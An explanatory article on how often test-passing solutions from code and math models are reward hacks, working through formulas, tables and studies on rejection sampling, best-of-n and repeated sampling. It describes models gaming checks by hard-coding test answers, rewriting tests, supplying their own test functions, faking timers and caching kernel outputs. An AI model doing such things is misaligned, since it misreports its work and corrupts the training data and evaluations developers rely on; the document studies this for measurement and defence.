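# How Many Test-Passing Solutions Are Reward Hacks When Problems Are Hard to Solve Honestly

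## What is counted when a sample passes the tests?

Reward hacking means earning a good score from an automatic check without doing the task it is meant to verify. For example, a language model asked to write a sorting function might produce code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Developers of models for programming and mathematics often train on model-written solutions that passed a check, so any hacks among them are treated as correct work. The share of hacks depends heavily on how often the model solves the problem honestly. When honest solutions are rare, hacks can make up much of what passes even if the model seldom hacks.

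### Automatic checks and their uses

A *sample* is one complete try at a problem. It may be a program, a worked answer, or the whole record of an agent (a model that runs commands and edits files) working on a codebase. In mathematics, the check usually compares the final answer with a stored one. In programming, it runs unit tests, which are short scripts that call the submitted code on fixed inputs and compare the results with expected outputs. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) drew programming tasks from 100,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. For each task, they restored the code to its state just before the change and asked an agent to make the change itself. The reward was 1 if the code passed all the tests that came with the original change and all the older tests for existing features, and 0 otherwise.

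Passing samples often become training data. In *rejection sampling*, developers draw many samples per problem, discard the failures and train a model on the rest, called the *accepted set*. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes the version for mathematics, which keeps solutions whose final answer is correct. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling a standard method for coding agents and says it drops every run whose patch (its set of edits to the code) fails the tests. Zhang and colleagues applied this filter to runs by a strong teacher model, Kimi K3, and trained their own model on those that earned a reward of 1.

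A passing sample can also go straight to a user, as in *best-of-n*, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) applies this method to 500 real software issues, with 16 patches for each. In some of the variants it compares, the score comes from a model's grading as well as from tests. When the score is only pass or fail, all passing samples tie, and the user receives one of them more or less at random.

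In reinforcement learning, the result of the check becomes the reward, and training makes high-reward samples more likely. A common method in this literature is GRPO, which draws a group of samples for the same problem and scores each against the others. Developers often run rejection sampling first and reinforcement learning afterwards with the same check, so a loophole in the check affects both stages. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) collected about 16,000 solutions to an arithmetic puzzle from OpenAI's o4-mini and trained smaller models on the 15,599 that passed. They then rewarded those models for passing the same kind of test, with a small bonus for correct formatting.

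Zhang and colleagues write that their filtering "ensures that the retained trajectories are correct". That is true only if the tests reject every wrong solution, and there is good evidence that tests in general do not. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed a benchmark's whole test suite and then failed on a newly generated input. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found tests that accept wrong patches. An Anthropic engineer who had several instances of the Claude model work on a compiler concluded that the check has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude solves the wrong problem.

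### Four samples that pass

Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The test file has three cases: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [10, 20] should give 10, and [5, 9, 7, 1] should give 7.

One sample removes duplicates, sorts what remains and returns the last value but one. This is a genuine solution.

Another sample contains an honest mistake. It sorts the list and returns the second-to-last value without removing duplicates, so on the list 4, 4, 1 it would return 4 when the right answer is 1. The sample passes because no test list contains a repeated number.

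A reward hack for the same problem compares the input with the three test lists, returns the stored answer when it finds a match, and returns 0 for anything else.

A sample is hard to classify if it contains the correct function but also rewrites the test file so that every comparison succeeds, because it would have passed without the rewrite.

The term *false pass* covers any wrong sample that the check accepts, including both the forgotten duplicates and the stored answers. Many published figures count false passes because the easiest way to find bad samples is to run extra tests that the model never saw, and those tests catch both kinds. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents hard programming problems and withheld up to 30% of the tests. Of 145 submissions from Claude Code, running the 2025 model Sonnet 4, six passed the visible tests and failed a withheld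 one. The researchers read the code and found that two of the six were honest programs that ran too slowly, one had hard-coded test answers, and three used what they call heuristics, such as computing small inputs properly and returning a fixed value for large ones. They class heuristics as misaligned behavior but do not call them reward hacks. The six false passes therefore include one hack on their definition and four on a broader one.

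In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied a setting where the prompt shows a few example tests and passing them is enough for the reward. They count a sample as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every other test. They class a half-right algorithm that happens to fit the examples as "other". This rule keeps honest near-misses out of the hack count, but it also misses any hack that passes even one unseen test by luck.

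Researchers disagree most about whether to count a correct solution that also tampers with the tests. Khalifa and colleagues define a hack as a sample that passes the test but does not solve the puzzle, so they do not count tampering when the answer is right. Gabor and colleagues do count it. Google's Gemini once edited the test script although its solution was correct, and they recorded a reward hack. Deng and colleagues count a working solution as a hack if the model also writes a harmful test function, because they take this to show intent. In one of their settings, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but does not show the function. The model can write its own version, which the grader then runs. They call that version harmful if it accepts a placeholder that always returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is weaker than the real tests.

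The choice of what to count as a hack can change the result substantially. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same `run_tests()` loophole and took no measures against hacking in one run. Over the last ten steps of that run, 53.40% of all samples passed only through their own test function, while 36.95% solved the problem. Every correct sample had also defined its own test function. Hacks therefore make up 59% of the passing samples if correct solutions don't count as hacks, and 100% if every sample that defines its own test function does. The second figure probably overstates cheating, since a model can write a sound test function, and Li and colleagues say that their label does not measure intent.

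Strictly defined, a reward hack exploits the check *instead of* doing the task. By that definition, the fourth sample counts as a genuine solution, although someone who wants training data free of tampering would still discard it.

### Rates per sample, per pass and per problem

Four quantities describe what happens when a given model tries a given problem:

- The *honest solve rate*, s, is the probability that one sample passes because it solves the problem.
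- The *exploit rate*, h, is the probability that one sample passes through a reward hack.
- The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one sample passes for any reason. Leaving honest mistakes aside, p = s + h.
- The *hack share*, H, is the fraction of passing samples that are reward hacks. On one problem, H = h / (h + s).

Suppose a developer draws 50 samples on each of 20 problems, 1,000 in all. Forty samples pass, and 10 of the 40 are hacks, each on a different problem. Hacks then make up 1% of all samples and 25% of passing samples, and 50% of the problems have at least one hack.

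| Problems | Samples | Genuine passes | Hacks | Hacks as a share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 that the model solves now and then | 250 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 that it solves rarely | 250 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 that it only hacks | 250 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 with no passing sample | 250 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All 20 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 | 25% |

Hacks are 1% of all samples and 25% of passing samples, and they appear on 50% of problems. Someone monitoring the model's behavior may want the 1% figure, but if a model is trained on the passing samples, 25% of its training data will be hacks. If 5 of the 30 passing samples counted as genuine were actually honest mistakes, extra tests would flag 15 of the 40 passing samples as wrong. Treating that 37.5% as the share of hacks would overstate the true 25% by half.

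The per-problem figure is the hardest to compare across studies because it grows with the number of samples. At an exploit rate of 1%, the chance of at least one hack in n samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for 50 samples and over 99% for 500. Counting any one success in the same way makes models look better. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the common score pass@k, which counts a bug as fixed if any of k samples fixes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) marks a whole series of consecutive games as hacked if the agent hacked in any one of them, so a longer series has more chances to be marked as hacked.

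The same count can give different rates depending on the denominator. The six Claude Code submissions that passed the visible tests but failed the withheld ones are 4.2% of all its submissions and 8.7% of those that passed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues wanted to compare their result with the 5% that Anthropic had published for the same model, but could not tell which denominator Anthropic had used.

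Counts of exploit attempts reflect a model's tendencies, but they don't directly measure h, which includes only hacks that pass. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, counts an attempt whenever an agent runs commands that show an intent to exploit, even if the agent later reverts the action or a safeguard blocks it. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take hours, 13.8% of 1,300 runs contained at least one exploit-shaped action, and 10.2% submitted work with a clear bypass of the check. None of those bypasses earned a reward, so the audit found no hacks that would count toward h, though it could have missed exploits that left no trace.

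*X-Coder* (2026) reports a similar case with more passing samples. Its researchers read 700 solutions from a model after reinforcement learning and found hacking patterns in 60 of them (8.6%), most of which had hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs. The hidden tests rejected 59 of the 60, so only one of the 566 passing solutions (0.18%) contained a hacking pattern. That solution also contained a correct general algorithm, with the hard-coded values left over, so on the strict definition the hack share was again zero. Filtering can thus lower the proportion of hacks if the check rejects a larger share of hacks than of honest attempts.

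### What "hard" means

In this calculation, a problem is hard if a particular model has a low honest solve rate, s, on it. Other definitions are common. Zhang and colleagues call a task hard if the original change added 1,000 or more lines of code. *X-Coder* uses a classifier trained to predict the rating that a competitive programming site would give a problem. Code length and predicted rating may correlate with a low s, but they don't measure it.

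Li and colleagues ranked 353 problems by how often their starting model solved each one. That model was still correct on 52% of samples in the hardest third, so these problems were hard only relative to the rest of the set. The ranking also differed from the dataset's own difficulty labels. After training with their preferred audit method, the models were correct on 60% of samples in the hardest third and 68% on problems labelled hard. The value of s also depends on how the model is run, not just on its weights. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) selected mathematics problems on which one model had a low success rate, and found that 5.54% of its solutions were correct under ordinary sampling. Injecting random embeddings into the model's input raised that to 17.45% on the same problems.

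Someone collecting training data normally sees only passes and failures, which give an estimate of p. Splitting p into s and h requires a second, better judge. Khalifa and colleagues could make the split exactly, because their puzzle is simple arithmetic that they verify against the original numbers. Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 samples per problem in one setting and 256 in the other, and labelled every sample as correct, hack or other. Without a second judgment, a pass rate of 4% could mean that the model solves the problem honestly one time in 25, or that it never does.

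A *broken problem* has a check that no honest solution can satisfy, so s = 0. Gabor and colleagues call nine problems ambiguous, and some of these are close to broken because many outputs are valid but the tests accept only a single arbitrary one. Any run that passes a broken problem is a hack. Zhang and colleagues would wrongly count such a run as a sign that the task is sound, because they take a pass to mean that a strong model managed to solve it.

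## How can a rare exploit make up most of the passing samples?

Hacks can also make up most of the passes on problems that are not broken, if the model rarely solves them honestly. The tests reject nearly all of the samples, and the share of hacks among those that pass depends on how the exploit rate compares with the honest solve rate, even when both are very small.

### The formula for one problem

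Suppose a model tries one problem 10,000 times. It exploits the check in 0.5% of samples and solves the problem honestly in another 5%. On average, 50 hacks and 500 genuine solutions pass, so hacks make up 50 of the 550 passing samples, or about 9%.

In general, n samples contain on average n × h hacks that pass and n × s honest solutions that pass. Dividing the hacks by all the passes cancels n and gives the hack share:

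H = h / (h + s)

The odds that a passing sample is a hack are the ratio of hacks to honest solutions, h to s. In the example, they are 0.5 to 5, or 1 to 10. Odds are convenient because a tenfold fall in s always makes them ten times higher.

The following table keeps the exploit rate at 0.5% and varies only the honest solve rate.

| Honest solve rate (s) | Genuine passes per 10,000 samples | Hacks per 10,000 samples | Odds of a hack | Hack share (H) |
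|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 5% | 500 | 50 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 5 | 50 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The model hacks equally often in every row. The hack share rises from 1% to 91% only because genuine solutions become rarer, and hacks become the majority of passing samples once s falls below h.

At the bottom of the table, halving the exploit rate only lowers the hack share from 91% to 83%. Lowering the share to 9% would require an exploit rate of 0.005%, or one hack in 20,000 samples.

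A better check also changes the odds by a fixed factor. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a check multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by the check's probability of accepting a correct sample divided by its probability of accepting a wrong one. Suppose a developer adds a second check that accepts every genuine solution and catches 90% of the hacks that passed the first. The odds of a hack then fall tenfold, which moves each problem one row up the table. On the hardest problem, half of the samples that pass both checks would still be hacks.

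### The base-rate fallacy

The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 8 of the 107 people who test positive, about 7%, are ill. Doctors who see these figures often put the chance of illness at around 75%. This is an example of the base-rate fallacy, judging a result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

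With model-written code, passing the tests corresponds to a positive result, and a genuine solution corresponds to the disease. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and only one in 200 wrong ones, and the model writes a correct program once in 2,000 tries. Then 10,000 samples contain 5 correct programs, which all pass, and 9,995 wrong ones, of which about 50 pass. So about 50 of the 55 accepted programs, or 91%, are wrong. If those wrong programs are all hacks, this is the last row of the table.

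In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) write the formula for mathematics problems in terms of the probability that the model is correct and the probability that the check accepts a wrong answer. As long as the check has some chance of accepting a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among the passes approaches 100% as the model's chance of being correct approaches zero.

The effect is large even at less extreme rates. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) estimated the relevant rates for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The model's samples were correct 87% of the time on the easier problems and 13% on the harder ones, and the tests accepted about 25% of its wrong programs. At these rates, false passes make up about 4% of the accepted samples on an easier problem and 63%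 on a harder one. These false passes include honest mistakes, and the calculation assumes that the tests are equally lenient on easy and hard problems.

The fallacy is easy to commit here because the share of all samples that are hacks is easily confused with the share of passing samples that are hacks. The first is 0.5% in every row of the table. The second is never 0.5%, and in the last row it is about 180 times as high.

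A low pass rate does not prove that most passes are bad, however, because h may be lower still. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied repeated sampling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems graded only on the final number. They read some of the solutions that reached the stored answer on problems where Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded at most 10% of the time. Excluding one problem with a wrong stored answer, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 12 cases. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because faulty reasoning seldom leads to exactly the right number, so false passes were rare even compared with a low honest solve rate.

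### More samples under a pass/fail check

On a single problem with a pass/fail check, drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but it does not change the expected hack share, because every pass has the same chance of being a hack. The next table uses the hardest case from above, with h = 0.5% and s = 0.05%.

| Samples (n) | Hacks expected | Honest solutions expected | Chance that something passes | Chance that an honest solution appears | Hack share (H) |
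|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 42% | 5% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 39% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 5 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 91% |

In a run of 1,000 samples, the problem almost always looks solved, but an honest solution appears only 39% of the time. In about 60% of runs, every passing sample is a hack.

This matters for scores like pass@k, which need only one passing sample per problem. Brown and colleagues raised such a score from 15.9% to 56% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, by drawing 250 samples per problem instead of one. An increase like this measures ability only to the extent that the tests reject wrong patches. In the example with 1,000 samples, at least one sample would pass 99.6% of the time, about two and a half times as often as the model would find a real solution.

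A user of best-of-n fares worse still. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the case where the system returns a random passing sample. In the notation used here, the chance of returning an honest solution is:

(1 − H) × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The first factor is the share of passes that are honest, which does not depend on n. The second is the chance that anything passes, which rises towards 1 as n grows. With 1,000 samples, the user receives an honest solution only 9% of the time, although the samples contain one 39% of the time. The chance of receiving an honest solution cannot exceed 9.1%, however many samples are drawn.

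It also makes no difference whether the system returns a random pass or stops at the first one. On competitive programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success rate as using the full budget, with 5–25% less computation.

Stroebl and colleagues likewise conclude that resampling cannot lower the probability that an accepted solution is wrong. This holds for any single problem. When passes from many problems are pooled, the probability can change, because a larger sampling budget also adds passes from problems that had none before.

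### Selection by a graded score

Some checks produce a score instead of a pass or fail result. For example, a developer who wants fast code may sample many programs, discard any with incorrect output and keep the fastest. Sampling more programs can then raise the hack share on a single problem.

Suppose an exploit outscores every honest solution. It then wins whenever it appears at least once in n samples, which has this probability:

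1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

At h = 0.5% and n = 500, this is 92%. The expression does not depend on the honest solve rate, so the result also holds for easy problems. The following table assumes that the model solves the problem honestly in 50% of samples and hacks in 0.5%.

| Samples (n) | Chance that a hack is returned, choosing a random pass | Chance that a hack is returned, choosing the top score |
|---|---|---|
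| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 39% |
| 500 | 1% | 92% |

Exploits with unbeatable scores occur in practice. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The score was the speedup over a reference program, and a kernel counted only if its output was correct. The benchmark reused the same input memory in repeated runs, so an agent wrote a kernel that stored its first output and returned it in later runs. On one task, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times, while the team's final genuine kernel reached about 93 times. But a high speedup alone isn't proof of a hack, since the team's genuine kernel for another task was about 1,100 times faster than the reference.

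The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 agent submissions as exploits, or 14.5% of the total. In 134 of them (3.3% of all submissions), the agent had replaced the timing functions so that they returned falsely short run times, which can beat any honest program's time. If every sample had a 3.3% chance of doing this, the top scorer among 21 samples would more likely than not be a hack. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less numerical precision than the task required. That saves time but doesn't necessarily beat the best honest kernel, so the formula above may not apply.

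More sampling can improve the results before it makes them worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs whose true quality ranges from 0 to 0.9. The output with the highest score has a true quality of 0.1 and appears 0.5% of the time. The output with the highest true quality has the third-highest score and appears 16% of the time. A single random output has an average quality of 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight samples raises the average to 0.68, because the best output often appears and usually scores higher than the common bad ones. With 500 samples, the rare bad output is chosen 92% of the time, and average quality drops to about 0.12.

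Graded selection can also work against hacks. If every honest solution outscores the exploit, a hack is selected only when no honest solution appears. With h = 0.5%, s = 0.05% and 10,000 samples, a hack is selected about 0.7% of the time, compared with 91% when a passing sample is picked at random. Iyengar proves that as n grows, the chance of returning a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than their share among all passing samples.

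Iyengar's data include both cases, though for wrong answers in general, not hacks specifically. On competition mathematics, the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers was correct 86–93% of the time, while accepting or rejecting answers with model judges gave about 81%. On difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge.

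One possible remedy is to choose randomly among the high-scoring samples, favoring those with better scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew, the top-scoring action was more often one that the scorer had overrated. Randomizing the choice among 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

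### When no honest solution can pass

If s = 0, then H = 1 for any exploit rate above zero. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such problems by making the unit tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions fails, so any pass means it took a shortcut. The pass rate on these problems therefore measures h directly.

Broken problems also occur by accident. In one GSM8K problem, a man loses an average of $3.50 per horse race, but the stored answer is $3. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the stored answer in 10,000 tries, while the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave it at least three times. These false passes gave the weaker model the better result on this problem, but they were probably honest arithmetic mistakes rather than hacks.

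A problem that is too hard for the model can have the same effect as a broken one. *Kevin* (2025) describes early attempts to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write GPU kernels. The model often copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel. When it could not write a correct kernel, these hacks were probably the only samples to earn a positive reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which amounts to raising s. They still saw some hacking, such as kernels that optimized only the simple operations and left the compute-heavy ones unchanged, so they added stricter checks.

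It is hard to tell an impossible problem from a very hard one by pass counts alone. With a hack rate of h = 0.5% and 1,000 samples, the chance that at least one sample passes is 99.3% if the honest solve rate s is 0, and 99.6% if s = 0.05%.

### What the formula assumes

The calculations above treat the samples as independent, which is reasonable when a developer runs the same model with the same prompt many times, but less so when later attempts build on earlier ones. In the system that Luo and colleagues used, a planning agent received the best kernel so far and suggested the next changes to several coding agents. If an exploit became the best kernel in such a system, later attempts could inherit it, and h would jump after the first success.

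The formula also assumes that h and s are fixed for a given model and problem. The tables hold h at 0.5% even as s falls, although models may exploit more or less often on harder problems.

The honest solve rate counts only correct solutions that pass the tests, so tests that reject correct solutions raise the share of passing samples that are hacks. If faulty tests reject half of the honest solutions but none of the hacks, the odds that a passing sample is a hack double. Such tests are common. When Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems, at least one correct solution failed the tests for 35 of the problems.

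Finally, the formula leaves out programs that pass despite an honest mistake. Stroebl and colleagues examined ten programs that passed the standard tests but failed more thorough ones, and the recurring faults were ordinary ones, such as mishandling an empty list or running too slowly. If m is the probability that a sample contains such a mistake and still passes, the hack share becomes h / (h + s + m). Suppose h = 0.5%, s = 0.05% and m = 0.45%. Hacks are then 50% of the passing samples instead of 91%, but only 5% are genuine solutions.

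## Why does more sampling raise the share across a set of problems?

On a single problem, drawing more samples doesn't change the expected hack share. Across a set of problems, the share can still rise, because a pass after many failures is more likely to be false than one on the first attempt. This seems contradictory, since earlier failures don't affect independent samples.

The failures do affect which problems still need samples. Easy problems usually pass within an attempt or two and drop out, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a larger share of the passes are false. Stroebl and colleagues observed this on short Python problems and described it using a simple model with two kinds of task.

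### Two kinds of task

The model's values come from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks, which Llama solves in at least half of its samples, make up 58% of the set, and hard tasks are the other 42%. As in the earlier example, 87% of samples are correct on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 such tasks and samples each one until a program passes.

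| Attempt | Easy tasks still open | Hard tasks still open | Correct passes | False passes | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 580 | 420 | 559 | 110 | 16% |
| Second | 57 | 274 | 85 | 61 | 42% |
| Third | 6 | 179 | 28 | 39 | 58% |
| All attempts until every task passes | – | – | 716 | 284 | 28% |

The tests reject about 10% of samples on easy tasks and 65% on hard ones. As a result, 83% of the tasks left for the second attempt are hard, as are 97% of those left for the third. The share of passing solutions that are false rises towards 63%, the share on hard tasks alone.

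Nothing changes from one attempt to the next on any given task. The final 28% is the average of the false shares on easy tasks (3.6%) and hard tasks (63%), weighted by the number of each.

Rao and colleagues prove a more general version for a problem whose solve rate is unknown. They assume that every solve rate is equally likely beforehand and that the check is equally lenient on all problems. The later the first pass comes, the more likely it is to be false, because a long run of failures suggests a low solve rate, and a low solve rate makes any pass more suspect. Their human graders found the same trend in mathematics, where the share of passes with wrong or unsound solutions rose from 28% to 49% as problems took more attempts.

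### Which passes the developer keeps

Whether the share rises depends on which passing samples the developer keeps. If the developer draws ten samples for every task and keeps all the passes, the false share is 16%, the same as with one sample. Each easy task contributes about nine passes and each hard task about three and a half, so most passes still come from easy tasks.

More sampling raises the share of reward hacks when the developer stops sampling each problem at its first passing solution, or keeps only one passing solution per problem so that easy problems don't fill the dataset. Each problem with a passing solution then counts equally, and extra samples mainly add problems that had none before.

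The next table applies this to reward hacks on 400 hypothetical problems. The exploit rate is 0.5% on every problem. The honest solve rate is 50% on the first hundred, 5% on the second, 0.5% on the third and 0.05% on the last.

| Samples per problem | Problems with a pass | Hacks, keeping one pass per problem | Hack share, one pass per problem | Hack share, all passes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
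| 1 | 58 | 2 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 158 | 15 | 9% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 305 | 80 | 26% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 151 | 38% | 3.5% |

Going from 100 to 1,000 samples adds a pass on about 95 more problems, and about 75% of those passes are hacks, a higher share than average. A developer who looks only at the number of problems with a pass would see steady progress from 305 to 400.

Keeping every pass holds the overall share of hacks at 3.5% because the dataset consists mostly of solutions to easy problems. On the hardest hundred problems, 91% of the passing samples are hacks under either rule.

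Exploits also bring hard problems into the accepted set sooner. In the hardest group, the first honest solution takes 2,000 samples on average, but the first pass of any kind takes about 180. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports a related effect in simulations where the check sometimes accepts wrong answers. False passes ended the search on hard problems early, and at intermediate budgets this increased the number of problems solved by a method that samples each problem until it passes. For a dataset, however, stopping early on a hard problem means keeping the false pass and giving up on the honest solution.

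### Measurements on short Python problems

Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of basic programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They filtered programs with the original unit tests, then checked whether the passing programs were really correct by running the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend the same tasks. They used at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. For Command Light, a weak model that often produced no passing program, they raised the HumanEval+ figure to 1,000.

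They also removed tasks with signs of faulty tests. On 28 MBPP tasks, for example, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in how the extended tests compared large numbers, so counting these programs as false would have inflated the result.

Weaker models had a larger share of incorrect programs among those that passed the original tests, and this share fell almost linearly as single-sample accuracy rose. For many of these models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so they could not match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy however many programs they sampled.

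The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks than on the full sets.

In a reanalysis of the HumanEval data, Iyengar found that the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models than from weaker ones. They accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, and model strength correlated strongly with this acceptance rate across 17 models. This is probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to being right.

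A weaker model can still have the higher false share because it writes many more wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's acceptance rates, 1.35% of the weak model's samples are false passes and 10% are correct, which gives a false share of 12%. More of the strong model's samples are false passes, 3.1%, but its false share is only about 3% because 90% of its samples are correct.

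### The best number of attempts

A false pass can do harm, such as putting a bug into a product, so Stroebl and colleagues asked how many attempts are worth making when false passes are penalized. They gave each HumanEval task up to K attempts and took the first program that passed. A correct program scored 1, a task with no pass scored 0, and a false pass received a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the 200 samples.

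Computation was free in this experiment, yet the best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted.

The two-type model makes the reason clear. Another attempt pays off only if the correct passes it adds outweigh the penalties for the false ones. If the penalty is C, the false share of the new passes must be below:

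1 / (1 + C)

For C = 1, the limit is 50%. The false share is 42% at the second attempt and 58% at the third, so the developer should stop after two. For C = 4, the limit is 20%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile. Once C exceeds about 5, even the first attempt loses more than it gains, so the developer is better off not using the model.

With C = 1, a developer who knew which tasks were easy would do best to sample those until they pass and skip the hard ones, where 63% of passes are false. Limiting the number of attempts is a rough substitute for this knowledge, because a task that has failed several times is probably hard.

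The false share rose sharply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, which had a much higher best number of attempts, especially when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

Iyengar's acceptance rates suggest that the false share may rise more slowly for weak models whose wrong programs rarely pass, although nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If the tests in the two-type model accepted 2% of wrong programs instead of 25%, the false share would be 1.6% at the first attempt and could never exceed 12%. The developer should then keep sampling until something passes, even with a penalty of 4.

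### How much solve rates vary

Problems in real sets vary in difficulty, and the effect depends on how many have very low solve rates. Brown and colleagues measured solve rates by drawing 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 GSM8K problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the stored answer in more than 75% of samples on 84 problems, in 25–75% on 29, in 10–25% on 10, and in less than 10% on 5.

Success rates varied more between problems on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The same model succeeded in 27% of its samples on average. If all 128 problems were equally hard, ten samples each would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, Iyengar calculates 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Brown and colleagues report that 100 samples reached the stored answer on 83% of problems and 10,000 samples on 98%. The model therefore first passed about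 20 of the 128 problems between the 100th and 10,000th samples.

The contrast is greatest for a small model on competitive programming. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved per sample, 10,000 samples would have solved about 86% of them.

On one problem with pass rate p, the chance that k samples all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. The average failure rate across a set of problems often falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this happens when the density of pass rates near zero follows a power law, proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. A smaller b means that more of the problems are extremely hard.

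This result gives a rough estimate of how quickly hacks take over. Suppose the exploit rate h is the same on every problem, and honest solve rates near zero follow the power law. Among the problems that have failed many times, the average honest solve rate just before attempt k is then about b/k. The odds that a first pass at attempt k is a hack are h to b/k, which is the same as:

h × k / b

The odds that a first pass is a hack therefore grow in proportion to the attempt number. When b = 1, solve rates are spread evenly near zero. With h = 0.5%, a first pass at attempt 200 is then as likely to be a hack as not, and by attempt 1,000 the odds are 5 to 1 in favor of a hack. With the same h and b = 0.3, a first pass is more likely to be a hack than not after about 60 attempts.

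Adding a second model does little to reduce the number of hard problems, because models tend to fail on the same ones. In Iyengar's analysis of MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and 38 of the 128 problems had solve rates below 5% for both models. Mixing the two models raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

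### From honest mistakes to reward hacks

The false passes in these programming experiments seem to be mostly honest mistakes that incomplete tests missed. In one HumanEval task, the program has to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The same selection effect applies to hacks if the exploit rate falls more slowly than the honest solve rate as problems get harder. The effect could be stronger for hacks than for honest mistakes. An honest mistake usually has to be nearly right to pass, so such passes should become rare on problems far beyond the model's ability. Writing a program that returns stored answers requires no understanding of the problem, so the success rate of this hack might stay the same however hard the problem is.

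However, some problems may offer no exploit that the model can find. Gemma-2B had no passing sample in 10,000 on about 93% of the CodeContests problems. A false pass rate of 0.05% would have produced around five passes on each of them, so for this model and these tests, false passes of every kind must have been extremely rare on most hard problems. The 0.5% used throughout the tables is an assumption. If a check rejects nearly all exploits, as in the *X-Coder* audit, almost no exploits are left for further sampling to select.

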